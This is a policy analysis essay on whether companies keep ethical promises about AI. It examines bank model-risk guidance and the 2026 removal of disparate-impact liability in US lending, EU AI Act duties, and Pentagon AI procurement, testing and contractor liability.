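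Palantir has told investors in its annual reports that it does not sell to the Chinese Communist Party. This is a real restriction on its business, and the company can be sued if those reports mislead investors. But the restriction also pleases Palantir's most important customer, the US government. Refusing to sell it a feature that endangered civilians would be much stronger evidence that Palantir cares about people other than its customers and investors.

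### Checks by regulators, investors and customers

Companies can be penalised for making false claims about AI. In March 2024 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. They neither admitted nor denied the charges. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but it did not have the technology to do this.

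It is much harder for a regulator to prove that a company is not "committed to fairness" than to check whether it has a particular piece of software. Penalties for false claims may therefore encourage companies to keep their ethical promises vague, because publishing an exact limit on their approval gap carries more legal risk.

Investors can object by selling their shares. In October 2024 Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, sold its roughly $24m holding in Palantir because it was concerned that the company's work for Israel might contribute to violations of international law. When one investor sells, another buys, so the company loses no money directly. Enough sales could lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares, but Storebrand's holding was far too small to do that, at about 0.02% of a company then worth roughly $100bn.

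Customers can punish a dishonest company by leaving, provided that they find out. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested this on 401 Americans with a story about an imaginary health insurer. Participants first read whether the insurer claimed to use AI. They then imagined falling ill, receiving less cover than they expected, and learning whether the insurer had really used AI to calculate it. They rated the company from 1 (bad) to 7 (good):

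| | Insurer used AI | Insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| Claimed not to use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that customers punish companies for hiding their use of AI but not for exaggerating it. Companies that falsely denied using AI scored 1.27 points lower than those that truthfully denied it. Companies that falsely claimed to use AI scored almost the same as those that did use it.

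The conclusion changes if one compares companies that did the same thing. Among companies that used AI, those that lied about it scored 0.37 points lower than those that admitted it. Among companies that did not use AI, those that falsely boasted about it scored 0.95 points lower than those that told the truth. On this comparison, boasting lowered the score more. Participants may have disliked any insurer that used or advertised AI, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate dislike of AI from dislike of dishonesty.

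The participants also learned the truth automatically, which real customers rarely do. The experiment tested reactions to claims about using AI, so customers might react differently to a broken ethical promise.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that customers sometimes react strongly when a company's actions don't match its public statements. The company had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use, then signed its own agreement with the Pentagon for all lawful uses. Nolan reports that some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. These customers had nothing to do with the military, but OpenAI depended on their money, whereas a contractor that sells only to governments has no such customers to lose.

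## How bank rules and their withdrawal change the incentive

Loan applicants can rarely punish a lender with a boycott, because few learn how its model treated other people. Most outside pressure on a bank comes from regulators and courts, which makes it hard to tell what the bank would do without them. A lender that stops testing its models for fairness once the penalty is gone was probably testing them to comply with the law, while one that continues has another reason, which might be profit, reputation or conviction.

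Two changes by American regulators in April 2026 provide a rough test of which safeguards banks keep when rules are relaxed. On the 17th, the three main banking agencies told banks that examiners would not criticise them for departing from guidance on managing their models, which mainly protects the banks' own money. On the 22nd, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule ending disparate-impact liability under its credit-discrimination regulation, which had protected applicants. If a bank keeps following the model guidance but cuts its work on disparate impact, that would suggest it puts protecting its own money ahead of protecting applicants. The test is only rough because banks can still be liable for disparate impact under other laws in some kinds of lending.

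### Guidance that protects the bank first

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. They defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misuses one that is sound. They expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, monitor them regularly, and have them tested by independent people with enough standing to force a change. They called this testing "effective challenge". Examiners judged banks by SR 11-7, and banks generally treated it as compulsory even though it was not law.

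Suppose a bank lends $1bn using a model that predicts borrowers will fail to repay 4% of the money, but they fail to repay 6%. The bank loses $20m more than it planned for, and a tester who spots the error early can save much of that. Suppose the same model also rejects 1,000 people who would have repaid. Comparing predictions with results will not reveal this mistake, because the bank never sees repayment results for people it rejects. This comparison therefore finds errors that cost the bank money more easily than errors that hurt applicants.

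Model testing can still help applicants as a by-product. A tester might find that the model treats a missing rent record as a series of missed payments. The bank would correct this to make more good loans, and people with short credit histories would benefit most. The model inventory and test records also help a fair lending team or a court find out which model rejected someone and what it relied on.

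SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, keeps most of these procedures. However, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and does not mention fair lending. It also omits damage to a bank's reputation, which SR 11-7 had listed among the possible harms. That listing had given a tester who suspected discrimination a reason to treat it as model risk.

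The agencies also tie the depth of testing to how much a model matters to the bank, judged by its purpose and by measures such as the size of the portfolio. A model for a $20bn mortgage business would get thorough tests. One for a $20m trial of loans to recent immigrants might get very light tests, although a wrongful refusal can hurt an applicant as much in either case. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

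SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing, and leave each bank to decide which controls to apply. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit model but not a language model that reads applications and recommends refusals, even though Bowen and colleagues found racial bias in such models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that bankers now have to sort out the problems of AI agents themselves. It cites a count in which US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though growth that fast usually starts from a small number.

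More guidance may follow. The OCC (2026) announced in its bulletin on the change that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The law firm Goodwin, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), interpreted an OCC risk report in May as a sign that guidance on AI was coming. The warnings Goodwin highlights concern fraud and cyberattacks, which threaten the bank and its existing customers more than its applicants. The framework the OCC issued to its examiners on 4 November creates no new duties for banks.

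Banks will probably keep testing their most important models anyway, because they would bear the $20m loss in the example whether or not an examiner asked about it.

### Reasons for a refusal

The duty to send an adverse action notice survived the changes of April 2026. A US lender must generally send it within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and can either list its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The regulation's official commentary describes one way to pick the reasons from a scoring model, which is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200:

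| | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Record of past payments | 90 | 80 | None |
| Total | 170 | 205 | 35 |

The lender would tell her that her credit history was too short. It would not mention her payment record, which was better than that of the people it narrowly approved.

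Explaining a refusal is simple when a model adds up points. A more complex model combines its inputs, so the lender needs separate software to estimate how much each one mattered, and two such programs may give different estimates. A language model's decisions are harder still to explain, because the explanation it writes may have little to do with what produced its answer. The duty to explain applies to both kinds of model. A bank that cannot work out why its software refused someone risks breaking the law with every refusal, so it has a reason to prefer models it can interpret or to pay for better explanations.

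The applicant can use the notice to correct a mistake in her records, or she can build up a longer credit history and apply again, and the bank may then gain a customer. But the notice contains no information about other applicants. If short credit histories are more common in one racial group, every rejected member of that group may receive an accurate notice, and none will learn of the gap from it. Someone has to compare the groups to find it, and disparate-impact liability gave lenders a reason to do so.

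### The argument over disparate impact

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule in force since 21 July, replaced this test with a statement that the act does not provide for it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* points out that the regulator had never taken this position in the act's nearly 50 years. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the draft rule, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

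The rule removes lenders' liability for unequal results they did not intend. Disparate treatment remains illegal, as does deliberately using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a trait such as race.

The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the credit act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on its ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. That phrase refers to consequences, and the credit act has no similar phrase. The old regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB argues that such reports cannot outweigh the words Congress enacted.

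Opponents pointed out that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans has no phrase about consequences either, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if the law covered only deliberate discrimination. The credit act's exemptions, such as permission to ask about marital status for certain purposes, instead protect lenders from claims of disparate treatment. This is a serious argument, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact. But four federal appeals courts had held or assumed, without much analysis, that it does.

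The CFPB also fears that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders into racial balancing, treating similar people differently because of race, which it considers contrary to the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. To avoid liability, a lender has to measure how its policies affect each race, and it may change a policy because of the result. The CFPB does not call the liability itself unconstitutional, and it argues that its reading of the act avoids the problem. Opponents replied that the Supreme Court has allowed such liability under other laws, that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders engaging in racial balancing, and that applicants do not compete for a limited number of loans.

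The point about competition is not always right. In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the one without an approval gap rejected some reliable borrowers whom the other would have approved. Those borrowers have some cause for complaint, even though the model applies the same rules to everyone and is never given anyone's race. But the constitutional concern is much weaker when a lender narrows a gap by buying better information about people with short credit histories, because it can then approve more of them without rejecting reliable borrowers from other groups.

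The CFPB adds that liability can deter lenders from trying new models that would expand access to credit. Fuster and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that machine learning could help disadvantaged groups get mortgages, but that it would also raise the rates some of them paid, which is a reason to keep checking those rates.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit act against many lenders that are not banks, took a matching position in August. On 29 October the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, reported the challenge in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework,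 Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it remains unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB, which itself accepts that they have the last word on what the act means.

### What still binds lenders

| Law | Loans it covers | Does it cover disparate impact? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Not according to the CFPB, but the Supreme Court has not decided | Federal agencies and applicants |
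| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home loans | Yes, according to the Supreme Court | Federal agencies and private plaintiffs |
| State laws | Varies | In some states | State attorneys general and, in some states, applicants |

Federal agencies are unlikely to do much to enforce the Fair Housing Act's ban on disparate impact. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) notes that a 2025 executive order made such cases a low priority for them. Most of the pressure on mortgage lenders will therefore have to come from states and private plaintiffs.

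A rejected applicant can still sue under the credit act and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Her chances may be best in the nine western states covered by a federal appeals court that accepted such claims in 1982. But the act protects a lender that follows an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down, so a lender may escape liability for loans it refused while the rule was in force. The act caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a class, which reduces the incentive to sue.

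The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans, student loans and most personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover them. Upstart and Earnest lend in these markets. The Earnest settlement is an example of a state acting where federal agencies may not.

Suppose a fairness team costs $1m a year in staff and software, plus $100,000 for each model it tests. A bank that still has to test its mortgage model saves only $100,000 by not testing its personal-loan model, while a company that makes only personal loans can save the whole $1.1m by closing the team. Specialist lenders therefore have a stronger reason than large banks to stop testing. A specialist that lends nationwide may still have to meet the rules of the strictest states, unless it runs a separate model for them.

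### What lenders have done since July

No lender appears to have announced that it has cut its fairness testing or that it will keep it. A lender that had cut testing would be unwise to say so, since a plaintiff in a mortgage or state case could use the statement. For now the evidence is mostly predictions and the industry's requests.

The CFPB expects lenders to spend less on testing models for disparate impact, documenting the business reasons for their policies and evaluating alternatives. It had no data to estimate the savings, but it put the one-time cost of adjusting at less than $10,000 for a typical lender. It acknowledges that some people may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more for it, but expects state law and the Fair Housing Act to limit this.

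A consumer group objected that the CFPB could not claim both that other laws prevent lenders from changing their behaviour and that lenders would save money, because lenders that cannot change their behaviour cannot save much. The CFPB replied that lenders would save on some things, such as examinations, whatever they did. That is a fair answer for examinations, but a lender that saves money by evaluating fewer alternative models will also find fewer of the fairer ones.

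The CFPB believes that lenders will keep reviewing their policies without the threat of liability, because they want to find profitable customers. One industry commenter claimed that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. The rule's opponents also think that fairness is profitable. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in another $2bn a year if they offered Black customers access to their products at the same rates as white customers. That averages about $167,000 for each of the roughly 12,000 deposit-taking institutions that the CFPB counts, before costs. Large banks would get much more, but for many lenders the extra revenue might barely pay for the staff to pursue it.

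Some lenders wanted to keep testing. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate the make-up of their applicant pool, typically by inferring race from surnames and addresses, and examine how their policies affected each group. The industry groups cited other laws, lenders' duty to serve local communities and lenders' business plans. The CFPB declined to add this confirmation to the rule, partly because it thought the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

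The lack of reassurance makes lenders' choices harder to interpret. The new rule still bans using neutral criteria as a stand-in for race when a lender intends to advantage or disadvantage people by race. A lender that drops an input because it lowers Black applicants' scores may worry about being accused of favouring them. A lender may therefore stop testing because it fears this accusation, not because it is indifferent to fairness.

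The rule also stops lenders from voluntarily using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme run for profit. The absence of such programmes will therefore not be evidence of lenders' values. A programme based on neighbourhoods, like the one Upstart proposed, might still be lawful if the neighbourhoods were not a deliberate stand-in for race.

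Lawyers and trade bodies mostly described what the rule would allow. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* told banks that the rule could reduce their compliance and litigation risk. Kaplinsky's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) praised the rule as a disciplined effort to bring enforcement back to the text of the act. America’s Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* welcomed the end of a test that it said could discourage innovative and inclusive lending. An anonymous commenter on the draft expected little change in how banks organise their fair lending work, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring claims. All of these expectations date from before the rule took effect, and some came from parties with an interest in its success.

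Better evidence will take time. Lenders chose most of their current models under the old rule and have little reason to pay for less fair ones, so any change is likely to come at the next update. July is also an imperfect starting date, because some lenders may have cut back earlier. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the Trump administration had already curbed fair lending supervision and enforcement. Many mortgage lenders have to report their applicants' race every year, so economists will be able to look for wider racial gaps in that market. No such records exist for most other consumer loans, where the rule matters most.

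### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union is adding duties for lenders, though later than it planned. Its AI Act of 2024 classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for software that detects fraud. The Act covers harm to people's fundamental rights, among other risks, whereas SR 26-2 addresses financial harm. Developers will have to check their data for bias, keep records and design systems that people can oversee. Lenders will have to assess how a system may affect the people it evaluates. The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a bank with a turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m.

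The act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. Many American lenders, by contrast, keep such data away from the people who build their models.

Lenders were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. European law already bans indirect discrimination by race or sex in services such as lending, so applicants still have some protection in the meantime. The delay mainly affects the duty to look for problems before anyone complains.

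A European bank that had prepared for August 2026 can now choose whether to start the new checks 16 months early. If it does, it may just be practising for the deadline. An American lender has no such deadline, so if it keeps testing its personal-loan model, that would be better evidence that it has its own reason to test, particularly if it lends only in states without a disparate-impact law.

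## How military purchasing and liability shape what is built

Defence contractors have no equivalent of the bank examiner who asks how a lender's model treats different groups. If the Pentagon wants targeting software that spares civilians, it has to make that a requirement, test for it and refuse software that fails. Lawsuits could give contractors another reason to take care, but American courts have protected them from many claims over military equipment.

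### From principle to product

Suppose the Pentagon decides that targeting software should rarely mistake a civilian for a fighter. The idea has to survive five steps before it protects anyone:

| Step | What the Pentagon might write or do | How the idea can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "AI should be reliable" | Officials never say reliable at what |
| Requirement | At most one civilian in 1,000 mistaken for a fighter | The programme office specifies only speed and price |
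| Contract clause | The contractor must meet the limit and supply the data to check it | The contract mentions ethics but leaves out the limit |
| Test | Testers try the software on realistic footage | They have too few staff or too little time |
| Acceptance | The Pentagon rejects software that fails | A senior official waives the requirement |

If the idea has an 80% chance of surviving each of the five steps, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving them all. The Pentagon can therefore have sincere principles and still buy products that don't meet them, even if most of the people involved do their jobs reasonably well.

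The Pentagon can fail to set requirements even when they would protect its own soldiers. In 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22bn for headsets that display information over a soldier's view of the battlefield. A year later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5bn, and most soldiers who used the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Those soldiers could complain to the Army, but civilians take no part in the trials of software that might misidentify them.

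### The five principles of 2020

On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that staff use judgment and remain answerable for what the AI does. "Equitable" means taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. "Traceable" means that staff can understand and audit the system's data and design, and "reliable" means that it has defined uses and passes tests for them. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

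An army that did not care about civilians would still want AI that is traceable, reliable and easy to switch off. Reducing bias does more to protect people outside the army, because a biased targeting system is likely to misidentify people from particular groups or places.

The principles are not legally binding in themselves, but the Pentagon can write them into directives and contracts. In May 2020 Nand Mulchandani, the chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI centre, said his staff had started putting ethics policies into requests for proposals, the documents that invite companies to bid. MeriTalk reported his remarks nine days after the centre and another agency awarded the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton an $800m order for AI to support warfighting.

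The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, went further. It began working the principles into its AI projects in March 2020 and published guidelines in November 2021, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. Contractors filled in worksheets with questions such as how they would prevent someone from manipulating a model and evaluate its performance.

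The worksheets did not work very well. Toh and Ayoub recount that the unit's 2022 review found contractors often left out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon also lacked the staff or tools to check the answers and depended on contractors to monitor themselves. A contractor in this position has little reason to answer fully, since a full answer might reveal a trade secret or a weakness and a vague one carries no penalty. The unit deserves some credit for recording the problem. In 2025 it removed the guidelines from its website, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

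### Guidance that buyers may never open

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and no timetable for writing any. Military officials told the auditors that such guidance would help them. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write it, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then each write their own. All agreed, but in August 2026 GAO still listed the main recommendation as only partially addressed. The Navy reported that it was waiting for the Pentagon's guidance before finishing its own.

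GAO was mainly concerned with getting useful products at a fair price, so it paid more attention to data rights than to civilians. But data rights also affect civilians, because the Pentagon cannot check how often the software misidentifies people if a contract leaves the contractor in sole control of the test data.

In 2026 GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies, and recommended that all four systematically collect lessons from them. Otherwise, an office that works out how to word a good testing clause may never share it.

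Guidance also exists in places where buyers may not look. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two hypothetical projects, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. At each required document or decision, they checked whether the rules gave clear, partial or no support for what an AI project needs.

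The process handled cybersecurity and step-by-step delivery consistently. It gave weak or no direction on training data, on tracing a model's versions, and on when to retrain a model whose performance has declined. Controls for human oversight were mostly in supplementary documents rather than in the strategies and plans that every project must produce. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a project team may need, and the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy and its 2023 toolkit are among the supplementary ones. An official with a deadline will write the test strategy because the project cannot proceed without it, but can ignore the toolkit.

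This study examines rules and an imaginary project, so it cannot show how often real offices overlook the supplementary advice. A count of ethical requirements in actual requests for bids would be more direct evidence, but none appears to exist. The nearest study, *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), analyses Pentagon calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 that mention AI, but it focuses on how they blur the line between basic research and weapons work.

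### Human judgment over the use of force

Weapons have a stricter rule. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while semi-autonomous ones attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive also requires realistic testing, and the department said that weapons with AI must be consistent with the 2020 principles.

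The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review each one before development and again before the armed forces start using it. Commanders can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, so the directive does not require a person to approve every strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version, and neither version defines "appropriate".

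The vague wording is defensible because the time available for human review varies. A crew facing an incoming missile has seconds, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days, so one fixed amount of review would be wrong for at least one of them. But an engineer cannot design software to an "appropriate" level. Somebody, often a contractor or an official with a deadline, has to turn the word into a number of minutes or a list of checks.

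Senior review does give contractors a commercial reason to keep a human in control. The review takes time and may end in refusal, and a contractor can avoid it by making an operator confirm each target. But the weapon would be semi-autonomous whether the operator examined the evidence carefully or made the 20-second check that one of Abraham's sources described in Gaza.

In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to undergo the senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true. Contractors may have been avoiding autonomous designs, which would mean the rule was working, or officials may have been lenient in classifying weapons as exempt. The Pentagon can waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Since 2025 Congress has required it to report these waivers, with reasons, to the defence committees.

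Toh and Ayoub also point to changes in the directive's wording. The 2012 version called for testing to "ensure" that weapons would minimise failures such as unintended attacks on civilians, while the 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence". The older version defined an unintended engagement as force that damages people or objects nobody meant to target, and the newer one defines it as force against them. If a missile hits the intended truck and kills a family beside it, the older definition would seem to cover the family's deaths, but the newer one may not. The Pentagon described the change as a clarification.

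The directive applies only to weapons, which seems to leave out software that recommends targets for people to attack. The Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum appears to cover such software. It requires impact assessments and testing for high-impact uses. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a year if they would unacceptably impede critical operations, and can renew the waiver indefinitely. Agencies must keep a list of high-impact uses but don't have to show it to Congress. As of March 2026, the Trump administration was still considering how to revise the memorandum.

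### The memo of 9 January 2026

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), which Hegseth issued as a memo on 9 January, changed what the Pentagon asks of its suppliers. It was one of three he issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. The memo affects each of the five steps:

| Instruction | Deadline | Step it affects |
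|---|---|---|
| Bring existing AI policy into line with the memo | None given | Principle |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and use them to choose suppliers | 90 days | Requirement |
| Put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services | 180 days (8 July 2026) | Contract clause |
| Make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release | Continuing | Requirement and test |
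| Set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute | Monthly meetings | Test and acceptance |

Hegseth wrote, under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", that the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In 2020 "responsible" had described the judgment and care of the people using AI, whereas Hegseth used it to describe a model that answers truthfully and a supplier that does not restrict its use.

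Truthful answers can protect civilians, because an officer who asks about a building needs to know if it is a school. The memo's ban on usage constraints is less reassuring. It plainly covers contract terms and might also cover a model's trained refusals, which the memo does not mention separately.

The waiver board could matter as much as the clause. It can waive requirements that are not in statute, which could include the 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09, since both are department policies. The memo mentions neither, but it lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

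Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and what it contributes to missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the last two measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that programme managers will neglect whatever the monthly report leaves out. The instructions do not require a count of misidentified civilians, although officials could choose to include such errors when they measure AI's contribution to missions.

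Programme managers must also design systems so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. This helps because the Pentagon often depends on a single supplier that can charge what it likes. The requirement also makes it cheaper to replace a supplier that insists on usage restrictions.

### Who should decide what is allowed

In his memo, Hegseth asserts the need for "any lawful use" terms but gives little argument for them. A good argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a use of AI, but the public has no such control over the managers of an AI company. Elected governments, rather than manufacturers, decide how to use tanks and aircraft.

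Militaries also have practical reasons to object to suppliers' restrictions. An officer may know secret details of an operation that the supplier cannot. A clumsy restriction on "targeting" could stop the officer from using a model to check whether a strike would hit a hospital. If five suppliers had five different policies, staff would have to remember which model they could use for which task. A supplier might also change its policy during a war.

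One weakness of the argument is its assumption that the law already settles what the military should do. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and require feasible precautions, but no American statute sets how long an officer must spend checking a target that software has proposed. A very short review might be lawful. Government lawyers usually decide such questions, often in secret, and few of their answers reach a court.

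The democratic argument against supplier control also depends on what kind of control the supplier wants. It is strong against a company that could switch off its model in the middle of an operation, which is a power no elected government should accept. It is much weaker against a company that states its limits before signing, provided the government can refuse the contract and buy a comparable product elsewhere.

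A supplier that accepts the clause can still build in other values. It can train its model to recognise schools more accurately, warn the user when intelligence appears outdated, or record who approved a strike. Because the clause stops the supplier from forbidding lawful uses, civilians' safety depends more on these features and on the Pentagon's willingness to request and pay for them.

### Testing in 30 days

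Thorough testing takes time. Suppose software is allowed to mistake at most one civilian in 1,000 for a fighter. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, because software with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass that many only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A team that can run 100 realistic trials a day needs 30 days. Under the memo's timetable, the military should have the new model by then, and the team will have to start again when the next version comes out.

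In 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons, and ended its use of outside contractors. The office oversees 268 systems, some of which rely heavily on AI. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cut does not halve the amount of testing, but it leaves fewer people outside a programme who can tell its managers that a test was too easy.

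Contractors have reasons to want some of this testing, since a drone that crashes embarrasses its maker in front of the customer. Toh and Ayoub report that Anduril acknowledged the value of finding faults in controlled settings after its drones crashed in Army and Air Force trials and a Navy exercise with its software went wrong. But a drone that flies perfectly may pass the same trials even if it misidentifies civilians such as farmers, unless the testers include them.

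The Pentagon's contracting methods can make these checks harder. Hegseth has told officials to buy software mainly through two fast routes. One treats the product as a commercial item, and the other, known as an "other transaction", is exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. Pentagon spending through other transactions grew from $1.8bn in 2016 to more than $18bn in 2024. Both routes attract companies that would not accept the usual paperwork. Officials can still negotiate strong safety terms, but fewer protections apply automatically, so more depends on whether officials think to ask for them.

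### Britain and the European Union

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a rulebook that turns the ministry's ethical principles into instructions for its own staff. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for the ethics of their AI, teams must assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

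Naming a responsible officer makes it harder to drop an ethical requirement unnoticed. It also gives suppliers a reason to prepare evidence, since an official who must sign a risk assessment will ask them for it. But JSP 936 is the ministry's own policy, and a later government could relax it without passing a law, much as Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" with a memo. A supplier therefore has to judge whether a safety feature that takes five years to develop will still win contracts when it is ready.

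The EU's AI Act does less for people affected by military AI, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The EU says this is because national security remains the responsibility of its member states and international law is a better framework for regulating AI in war. A company that sells one program for judging borrowers and another for finding targets will therefore have to check only the first for bias under the act. If it adapts the targeting program for civilian use, the act applies to that version.

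The exemption leaves each European government free to set stricter terms in its own contracts.

### When an injured person can sue

In the formula used earlier, the threat of lawsuits raises qF, the expected penalty. American law often lowers it for military contractors.

The main case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed during a training exercise, and the pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, whereas the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that federal interests can override state injury law in such cases, and set three conditions for protecting a contractor from claims over a design:

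- the government approved precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not

The Court reasoned that contractors would otherwise raise their prices to cover the damages, so the government would end up paying for its own design choices. Shielding the contractor is fair when the government did choose the design, because the company built exactly the hatch its customer ordered.

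But the conditions also affect what a contractor does before anyone is hurt. Suppose thorough civilian-error tests cost $10m, as in the earlier example of two bidders, and would remove a 5% chance of a $400m judgment. The tests would save an expected $20m, so they are worth paying for. If the contractor's legal defence would defeat nine claims in ten, the expected saving falls to $2m, and a company that cares only about profit will skip the tests.

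The duty to warn encourages a contractor to share what it knows, but not to find out more. A company that never tests its software on crowded streets has no results to report. Lenders that avoid searching for fairer models benefit similarly from ignorance. A contractor also has little legal reason to improve on the specification, since departing from it could weaken its defence against a lawsuit.

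*Koohi v. United States* (1992) went further, in a case about harm to civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf after its crew mistook the plane for a military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives and others sued the United States and companies that helped make Aegis, the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. By law, people cannot sue the government over the military's combat activities in wartime. The court took this to mean that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to people against whom it directs force, even by mistake, and that manufacturers should not owe them one either.

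This leaves the maker of a targeting system with a qF close to zero for harm to the people its mistakes are most likely to kill. The company can still lose sales if the buyer is unhappy. By contrast, a lender that wrongly rejects someone faces at least a small chance that she or her state's attorney general will sue.

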